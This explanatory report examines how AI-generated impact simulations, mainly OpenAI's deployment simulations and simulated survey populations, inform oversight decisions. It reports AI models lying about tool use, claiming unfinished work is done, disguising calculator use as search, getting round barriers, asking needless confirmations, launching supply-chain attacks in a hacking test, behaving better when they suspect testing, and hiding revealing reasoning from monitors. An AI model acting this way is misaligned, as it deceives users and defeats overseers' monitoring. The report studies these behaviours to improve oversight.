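# How persuasive AI-generated impact simulations affect human oversight decisions

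## What is an AI-generated impact simulation, and how could it mislead an overseer?

An impact simulation is a computer-generated account of what would happen if a system or policy were put into use. Planners in transport, public health and economics have long relied on such accounts. AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it), now write the account, play the people in it, or are themselves the systems whose effects are being simulated. An overseer is a person or body with authority to approve, restrict or stop a deployment, such as a ministry official or the group at an AI laboratory that signs off a release. Overseers have to decide before the real outcome exists, so they naturally want to see a simulated one. But a simulation can change an overseer's mind without containing any information about whether the particular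 deployment will do harm.

### Four kinds of simulation

A deployment simulation runs a candidate AI model on recorded real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this by replaying past conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply. A simulated population is a set of language-model agents that answer or interact as if they were people. Singapore's government technology agency, for example, has AI "citizens" react to a draft announcement. A written harm scenario is a story about how a deployment might hurt someone, such as a two-page account, written by a language model, of a tenant who loses her housing benefit because a screening system misread her payslips. Generated images or video show a possible outcome of a deployment. For example, a city council might watch a clip of delivery robots blocking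 a wheelchair user's path before deciding whether to license the robots.

A deployment simulation predicts a rate, such as the number of lies per 100,000 replies, which people can check after release by counting. The story about the tenant gives no rate, so even if it is entirely plausible, an overseer can't tell from it whether such a thing happens every day or once in ten years.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen ("next month, fewer than 10 in 100,000 replies will contain a lie about tool use"), and later events can show that it was wrong. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held ("if people use the new model as they used the old one, fewer than 10 in 100,000 replies will contain such a lie"), so a bad result may only mean that an assumption failed. An overseer who mistakes a conditional projection for a forecast overlooks the condition,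 and so sees no reason to ask whether the assumptions are sound.

### Who uses them, and for what

The clearest recent case of a simulation close to an approval decision is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test based on 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each generate that turn afresh. Another language model simulated the software tools' replies, and an automated monitor graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol.

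OpenAI released Astra, but it is hard to tell how much the simulation influenced that decision. The company features the result in the summary at the top of the card, but calls the simulation an additional signal about risk inside OpenAI, not a direct measure of safety outside it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published three months earlier, says that such simulations had already informed deployment decisions, but does not identify any of those decisions.

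Singapore's use is further removed from any approval. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, an app into which a public officer pastes a draft announcement. AI personas, which the team grounded in transcripts of real focus groups, then react to it. The team tried it on a sample Budget announcement about a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that co-funds wage rises for lower-paid workers. A persona of a small-business owner complained about cost and regulation. Another, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the three years of funding ran out. Rewording the announcement would not resolve that question, because it is about the policy itself. Officers decide what to rewrite and what to take to a real focus group. The agency calls the output hypotheses and warns against treating it as public opinion.

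CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, uses simulated customers to help make commercial decisions. Its *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes "agentic twins" that draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. Before launching a national pet-prescription service, its researchers questioned simulated pet owners, turned the answers into six concepts, and tested the concepts on the same simulated panel. They had a shortlist in three days, where ordinary research would have taken two to three months. But because the same panel supplied the ideas and evaluated them, any differences between the twins and real pet owners affected both steps. CVS Health (2026) says that simulations do not replace real-world research and only help it choose what to test in the market. CX Network's *How CVS Health created an always on customer using agentic twins* mentions that the company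 is also an investor in Simile, the start-up that supplies the technology, which is a reason to be slightly skeptical of its enthusiasm. The polling firm Gallup is moving more slowly. It has built agents from interviews with about 1,000 of its panel members and says it will consider broader uses only if the evidence supports them.

Of these, only OpenAI's simulation was relevant to deciding whether to release something that might do harm. In that case, the same company built the model, ran the simulation, and made the decision.

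### From question to decision

Before an overseer judges a simulation, someone chooses the question, sets the assumptions, runs the simulation, selects which runs to pass on, and presents them. Errors can enter at any of these steps or in the overseer's own judgment, and the overseer usually sees only what is presented.

The choice of question can largely determine the answer. OpenAI examined how Astra would handle the ordinary work of its own staff, and about 0.06% of tasks drew a serious flag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra into a very difficult simulated hacking exercise, where earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some were supply-chain attacks, which slip harmful code into software that other people build on. Both results appear in the same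 system card and they don't contradict each other, but an overseer who saw only one would form a very different view of the model depending on which one it was. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that by the time a simulation's output enters a rulemaking process, the choices of which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure are largely invisible.

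*Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) recounts the engineer Jay Forrester's 1971 argument that policymakers always decide with some model, usually one in their heads, and that a computer model at least makes its assumptions visible so that other people can adjust them. The Institute's test supports this argument. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell thirtyfold, from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Modellers call it sensitivity analysis when they change a model's assumptions in this way to see how far its results move.

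The argument applies less well to simulated people, because many of their assumptions aren't listed in any table. Focus-group transcripts may establish a persona's view of wage subsidies, but the language model fills in whatever they leave out from its training, and nobody has a list of what it learned there. A deployment simulation has fewer hidden assumptions but relies on one very large one, that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Its coverage is also limited. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded business accounts, outside developers' traffic and any conversation with a file attachment from their main ChatGPT study, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

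A simulation can also mislead because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a suspicion of being tested. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a decent check, at least for suspicions that the models put into words.

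I would be harder to satisfy about the monitor.

It judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and elsewhere in the card OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Fewer flags (34 against 73) could therefore mean better conduct, less revealing reasoning, or both, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Other tests in the card suggest better conduct. In one test of how the models responded to a warning or a barrier, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

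Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated people also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes language models giving a narrower range of answers than people do.

Choosing which simulation results to report is easy to abuse, and the abuse is hard to spot. Someone who runs a simulation twenty times and forwards only the mildest result has falsified nothing, and each run would pass inspection on its own. A team can also introduce this bias unintentionally, by rerunning the simulation whenever the result looks odd and stopping when it looks right. Williams and colleagues prevent some of this by freezing the grading procedure before release and applying the same procedure to real traffic afterwards.

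An accurate result can still mislead because of how it is presented. "Astra drew roughly half as many serious flags" and "the rate fell from 0.135% to 0.063%" describe the same finding, but the first sounds much more important. Totals also hide exceptions. Astra was flagged more often for hunting down credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Ethos' *AI in Government* (2025), from Singapore's Civil Service College, calls the general danger "a veneer of objectivity and precision". The same article cites the software company Salesforce as an example of careful practice. In 2020 Salesforce used simulated workers and policymakers to design a tax scheme, then checked the result in 125 games with more than 100 real participants, and set out the model's assumptions and limits in a "simulation card". Luke Hewitt, who studies how well language models predict experiments, told Miller that if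 the uncertainty is left out, people might trust a model too little in some cases and too much in others.

Finally, the overseer has to combine the simulation with all the other evidence, and may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a language model writes a harm scenario from the very risk report that the overseer has already read, adding a name, a street and a crying child but no new facts. These details add vividness, which is concrete, sensory or personal detail, whether or not it adds evidence. If the overseer's estimate of the risk changes, it changed because of the vividness. (A scenario can still be useful by pointing out a route to harm that the overseer had missed, but a single sentence could have done that.) Luo and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which a simulation enters the policy record and can become the baseline against which people calibrate later models, even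 if everybody called it provisional.

### A hundred deployments

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer reviews 100 proposed deployments without knowing which 10 are harmful. Given a plain report on each, the overseer stops 7 of the harmful deployments and 18 of the harmless ones.

If every report also includes the same reassuring simulation, and this halves both stopping rates, missed harms rise from 3 to 6.5 on average. With an informative simulation instead, whose content depends on what the deployment would really do, the overseer stops 9 harmful deployments and 9 harmless ones. The last row of the table shows the effect of an alarming simulation, again the same for every deployment, which turns half of the overseer's approvals into stops.

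| What the overseer sees | Harmful stopped (of 10) | Harmless stopped (of 90) | Harmful let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 7 | 18 | 3 |
| Reassuring simulation | 3.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Informative simulation | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Alarming simulation | 8.5 | 54 | 1.5 |

Discrimination is how well a judgement separates harmful deployments from harmless ones. A simple measure is the stopping rate for harmful deployments divided by the rate for harmless ones. With the plain report, the overseer stops 70% of harmful deployments and 20% of harmless ones, a ratio of 3.5. With the reassuring simulation, the rates fall to 35% and 10%, so the ratio is still 3.5. The simulation could not improve discrimination because it looked the same for all 100 deployments and so gave no information about which ten were harmful. The gap between the two rates, another common measure, shrinks from 50 percentage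 points to 25. With the informative simulation, the ratio is 9.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure that each deployment they approve is harmless, whichever simulation they saw. After the informative simulation, that confidence is about right, since 1 of the 82 approved deployments is harmful. After the reassuring one, 6.5 of 87.5 are harmful, or about one in thirteen, so the overseer is overconfident, meaning surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Good calibration alone is not enough. An overseer who said "90% likely to be harmless" about every proposal would be perfectly calibrated here, but that answer would not help anyone tell the harmful proposals from the harmless ones.

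Persuasiveness is how far a simulation moves judgements, and the reassuring and informative simulations are similarly persuasive. The reassuring one turned 12.5 stops into approvals, while the informative one changed at least 11 decisions, adding two stops and removing nine. Both leave the same number of harmless deployments stopped, so a developer who objected only to needless refusals would be equally happy with either. They differ in evidential value, which depends on whether the simulation would have come out differently had the deployment been harmful. An overseer cannot judge that from how convincing a simulation feels.

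If the overseer was too strict to begin with, a push towards leniency could be an improvement, depending on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless stop. Compared with the plain report, the reassuring simulation spares 9 harmless deployments but lets through 3.5 more harmful ones, so it is better only if a missed harm matters less than about 2.6 times as much as a needless stop. Even then, instructing the overseer to be more lenient would have had the same effect. The informative simulation is better than the plain report however the two errors are weighted.

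An alarming simulation can also mislead an overseer, and its effect is easier to mistake for diligence. With the alarming simulation, the overseer misses 1.5 harms instead of 3, which looks like better oversight to anyone who counts only missed harms. But the overseer also stops 36 more harmless deployments, or 24 for each additional harm prevented. The share of stopped deployments that are harmful falls to 14%, from 28% with the plain report. If the harmless deployments included a tool for spotting sepsis, for example, stopping it would harm patients.

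From here on, "improves oversight" means that overseers are better at telling harmful deployments from harmless ones, and that their confidence matches their accuracy. Stopping more or fewer deployments, feeling better informed, or becoming more confident does not count as improvement on its own.

Nobody can fill in the whole table outside an invented example. When an overseer stops a deployment, nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm. Luo and colleagues say this is why ordinary accuracy checks fail for policy simulations. Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments by using cases whose answers they already know. Developers can partly address it by publishing a forecast before a release and then counting the harms that occur.

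## How well does simulating a deployment predict an AI system's behaviour after release?

The fullest public test of a deployment simulation concerns GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the actual rates after release. They predicted most of the large changes in behaviour. But averaged over all 20 kinds, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

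### From old conversations to a forecast

The team first draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and has the candidate model write a new reply at one point in each. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. Next, the team finalises a grading prompt for each kind, and another language model uses these prompts to grade the simulated replies. The share of replies flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the two rates.

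The same grader produces both the predicted and observed rates, so a close match shows only that the simulated replies resembled the real ones. If the grader can't detect some kind of lie, it will miss that lie before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after the real rates already existed.

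The team preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, recording them before seeing the results. The first was that the simulation would forecast better than a naive baseline, the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The second was that it would also beat Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's older test set of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

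The team registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then made the simulator more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. All the GPT-5.4 results below use the April forecasts. The team had not looked at the real rates by then, so it could not have fitted the new forecasts to them, but no overseer could have had the April forecasts on release day. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the naive baseline (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

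### Large changes and small ones

Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, so most of these results are retrospective. Including the dishonesty categories, for which Challenging Prompts has no counterpart, lowers the simulation's accuracy on changes this large to 84%.

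The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only large changes. In the 14 cases where a rate changed by less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is close to chance. Nobody knows on release day which rates will change a lot, so nobody knows then which predictions the 92% figure applies to.

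The simulation's record still looks respectable when cases are sorted by the size of the forecast change, which an overseer does know. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the same 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. The forecast sizes are less reliable. For GPT-5.2, unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 in the simulation, while the real rate fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

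The table shows six of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, three where the simulation came closer than the naive baseline and three where it did not. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (naive baseline) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
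| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast of lying about tools. The rate of such lying more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. An overseer who relied on GPT-5.2's record would have had no warning.

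### Why a high correlation and a failed test can both be true

Williams and colleagues plotted 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases) against the real rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. A correlation of 1 would put every point on a straight line, so the plot looks impressive.

Most of that correlation comes from differences between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 2, a nearly 150-fold difference. From one release to the next, 9 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and none by a factor of more than six. Any forecast that puts fabrication as common and extremism as rare will therefore correlate well with the real rates, and last month's figures are enough to make such a forecast. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone,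 the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive baseline.

The preregistered test was stricter, checking whether the simulation forecasts better than a naive baseline, last month's figures. The score for each category is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, where *p* is the forecast rate of misbehaviour and *K* of the *N* real replies contained it. A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than the baseline's. The team then reversed the signs of the 20 differences in score in every possible combination. In 66% of combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real average did (a p-value of 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the claim that the simulation forecasts better overall.

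The test covered only twenty categories, and a few of them determined the result. The simulation's advantage over the naive baseline on lying about tools was about as large as its disadvantage on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, although the simulation would still be slightly behind without it. The team also reported a copying error. It had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting that one number moved the simulation from ahead of the baseline on average (p = 0.20) to behind it.

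The simulation's forecasts and the naive baseline's are typically off by the same factor, about 1.5. The simulation is off by more than a factor of two in 5 categories, compared with 7 for the naive baseline. But the simulation's largest error is a factor of 21, compared with about 5 for the baseline.

In its announcement of the method, OpenAI says that the simulation did substantially better than the baselines in categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but omits the overall result. The simulation came closer than the naive baseline in 8 of those 11 categories. Selecting large changes favours the simulation, because the naive baseline forecasts no change, so its error is exactly the size of the change. Among the nine categories that changed less, the simulation came closer in three.

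The simulation scored better than the older test, Challenging Prompts, in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this a confirmation, because they corrected the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Even so, the simulation's predictions depend on the candidate model, whereas the naive baseline makes the same prediction for every candidate, safe or dangerous. The results on direction suggest that the simulation's predictions vary between candidates in the right way. For an overseer deciding whether to release a model, that is more useful than a slightly better average score, as long as the occasional huge error doesn't involve something important.

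### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is a small deception in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so an overseer reading the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of that, when in fact it tripled. This deception does little harm, but the method could make equally large errors about more harmful behaviour.

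To find the source of such errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Because the users' messages in this run come from the deployment being predicted, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the artificial environment, such as a search tool that responds differently. The difference between the two simulations shows how much using GPT-5.2's conversations affected the original forecast.

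The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they have since fixed this. This diagnosis is encouraging, but confirming that the fix worked requires scoring a new forecast after another release. The two sources of error can also partly cancel out, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

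Using old conversations introduced little error here, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to a release that gives the model substantially new abilities to act, and they say their rates are conditional on the traffic they sampled. A deployment simulation therefore projects how the model will behave if traffic resembles the sample, but the team scores it as if it were a forecast of what will actually happen.

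Rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the rate changed more within one deployment than between deployments, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those months, which makes the comparison less reliable. The team took its conversations from a long period of past traffic and now thinks the most recent weeks might have been a better source.

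### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, and a developer simulates 1 million. The chance that the failure appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or just under 10%. To have a 95% chance of the failure appearing at least once, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations, and the audit would still have to detect it. After release, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

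OpenAI says its method is practical only for behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, and that finding rarer ones still requires attacks by human testers and searches for specific dangers. Sample size also limits what the Astra simulation can rule out. None of its 54,218 tasks was flagged at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000.

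Finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour is harder than counting known ones. The preregistered claim about new misbehaviour held for GPT-5.4, since the audit of real traffic found no new kind. But the claim depends on the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample, and there is little evidence for this. Only one new kind of misbehaviour appeared in ChatGPT across the releases the team studied, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. According to a reconstruction the team ran afterwards, the audit would have caught this behaviour before release, but the behaviour was fairly common.

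Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That could make it possible to find rare failures with fewer samples. It won't help with a failure that depends on a new ability if no old conversation gives the model a chance to use that ability.

### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Evaluation awareness could make a forecast wrong, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file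 called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified were homework or users trying out what the model could do.

A model may spot a test when asked but never think about it while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 0.018% of real replies and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

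This is a clear advantage over ordinary tests, but in chat it arises partly because a simulated conversation is real up to its last reply, so it contains little that could arouse suspicion. Work with tools is harder to simulate realistically. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of other models. OpenAI also reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra showed such reasoning in 41.1% of runs at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

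Evaluation awareness can also make a forecast overstate the risk, because a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing around it is real. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute could not say how far this explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the target is fake, the 12% attack rate is much less informative about what it would do to a real target.

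### Looking real and predicting correctly

An agent that writes code may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. A simulation has to supply the tools' responses. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the responses instead.

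OpenAI tested simulated runs on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A version of GPT-5.4 judged each pair of endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable store of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI repeated the test for Astra, the new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time.

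A simulation can pass this test and still get the misbehaviour rate badly wrong. In an invented case, a tool fails in 1 of every 1,000 real runs and the agent misbehaves after half of those failures, which makes 50 acts of misbehaviour per 100,000 runs. A simulator that is perfect except that its tools never fail would predict no misbehaviour. Yet even a judge who spotted every missing failure would have to guess on the other 999 pairs in 1,000, so simulated runs would pass as real 49.95% of the time. The example is plausible, since Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, which is one reason they let the simulator see the original run and its failures.

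Comparing the rates directly is more informative. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on Codex tasks it had already done, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). That is good evidence that the artificial tools work. It doesn't yet show that the method can forecast how a new coding agent will behave, because the real data came from the same model and tasks.

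### Have developers scored any later forecasts?

Williams and colleagues also give simulated rates for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no real rates from after its release. The alignment section of the Astra system card contains a new simulation but no comparison of an earlier one with real outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out about eleven weeks later, would be an obvious place to check the Astra result. It is unconfirmed whether that card, or the earlier one for GPT-5.6, compares any forecast with real outcomes. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release with a confirmed public comparison between forecasts registered without knowledge of the outcomes and the rates that followed.

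Scoring the Astra simulation would take some care because it compared Astra with Sol on identical tasks, and the two models don't do identical tasks after release. OpenAI has also widened its list of misalignment categories from 6 to 11, so older counts can't be compared directly with newer ones unless somebody runs the new graders on the old traffic. For each category, a useful system card entry would give the forecast, the previous model's rate and the rate after release, all from the same grader.

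Outsiders can already make rough forecasts of how a model will behave after release. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used OpenAI's recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. It is not yet known whether public data would work as well for coding agents or for other companies' models.

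## How well do simulated populations predict what real people will do?

Unlike OpenAI's deployment simulations, which replay messages that real people wrote, simulated populations consist of invented people. In the best published results, a language model predicted the effects of messages on Americans about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. But models often get the size of an effect badly wrong, and simulated people can give realistic answers yet react to a change quite differently from real people.

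### How the agents work

Each agent starts with a persona, a description that the program gives the language model. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) gives the example of a college-educated 39-year-old American man who placed himself at 87 on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 and owned a freezer and a vacuum cleaner. To simulate a survey, the program then adds a question and records the model's answer.

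Agents that interact need additional components, and *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the usual ones. A memory stores text about earlier events, which the program retrieves when it seems relevant. A planning step lets the agent set itself goals. An environment, such as a simulated town or social network, determines whom an agent can meet and what it can do.

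Older agent-based models ran on explicit rules written by the modeller. *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) uses a classic model of how a new product spreads. At each step, which often represents a year, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for everyone who hasn't bought the product. A person buys it if the first number is below *p*, the effect of advertising, or if the second is below *q* times the share of their neighbours who already own one. With *p* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.15, a person has about an 8% chance of buying that year if half their neighbours own the product. A critic who thinks neighbours matter more can raise *q* to 0.30, which increases the chance to about 16%, and rerun the model.

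Zeng and colleagues then imagine building the same model with language-model agents, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who prefers familiar routines. The modeller has to decide how long Novy and Stony talk, whether one conversation can represent a year, what each of them remembers the next year, and how strictly to keep them from drifting onto other topics, such as the weather. There is no parameter *q* to change. If Stony buys the product, the transcript may well include a reason, but nobody can confirm that the reason produced the decision.

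Simulations could be inaccurate even when anyone could inspect their rules. Larooij and Törnberg write that modellers often assumed whatever rules made sense to them, and that other researchers could almost never replicate the results, some of which were caused by software bugs.

### What they get right

The strongest evidence for simulated populations comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. In these experiments, researchers showed different messages to different groups and measured the effect as the difference between the groups' answers. The team used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version of the paper,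 *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the two.

The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain it. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The simulation must therefore contain some information that the forecasters lack.

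Extra training can improve the predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answers of 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with human answers in studies left out of its training.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) list five problems with simulations: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (giving the answer the user seems to want), "alienness" (answers that look right but come from an inhuman process), and poor generalisation to new settings. They think all five are tractable, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Overseers would need simulations to be much more reliable than that to approve something on the strength of one.

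### Realistic people, wrong effects

Much of the published validation of simulated populations that interact is weak. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that subjective checks, such as asking raters whether the agents seemed believable, were the main method in 22 and the only method in 15. Some researchers had a language model do the rating.

Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that human-like transcripts create an "illusion of validity". A language model writes believable conversation even if a simulated town doesn't behave like a real one, so believable transcripts are little evidence that the simulation is accurate.

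Comparing the agents' answers with real survey data is a better check, but it can still miss what an overseer needs to know. Suppose 60% of people support a scheme before reading a leaflet and 62% support it afterwards. A simulation that gives 65% and 60% is within five points of the real figure each time, but it wrongly shows the leaflet reducing support.

Li and Ji tested whether language models that give realistic answers also accurately predict the effects of interventions. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change, or none. They then had three language models answer as each participant. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that led to tree planting. The errors below are in points on a 100-point scale.

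| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models, shown similar people's answers | 22.8–25.0 | Worse than the basic prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models, told to reason from values to actions | Mixed | 5.4–5.8 |

With the basic prompt, the language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. The comparison slightly favors the regressions, because they were fitted to real participants' answers, which nobody has before a new policy starts.

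The third row is more worrying because choosing the prompt that made the simulated people most realistic usually made the predicted effects less accurate. This is a natural way to choose a prompt when the real effect is unknown. On the tree-planting task, it raised Claude 3 Haiku's error from 8.4 points to 44.2. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.10. All three models were small and are now old, so larger, newer ones may do better, but the finding is a good reason not to accept realism as a substitute for testing the effects.

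One possible cause is that simulated people act more consistently with their beliefs than real people do. Among the real participants, belief in climate change barely predicted effort on the task (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, and 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to actions. But that prompt also gave the smallest errors in predicting effects, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

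Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found something similar in three surveys about misinformation. Their simulated respondents tied sharing a false claim too closely to believing it, and largely ignored whom each person talked to. An overseer who relied on them might expect too much from a fact-checking campaign, because real people also share claims they don't believe.

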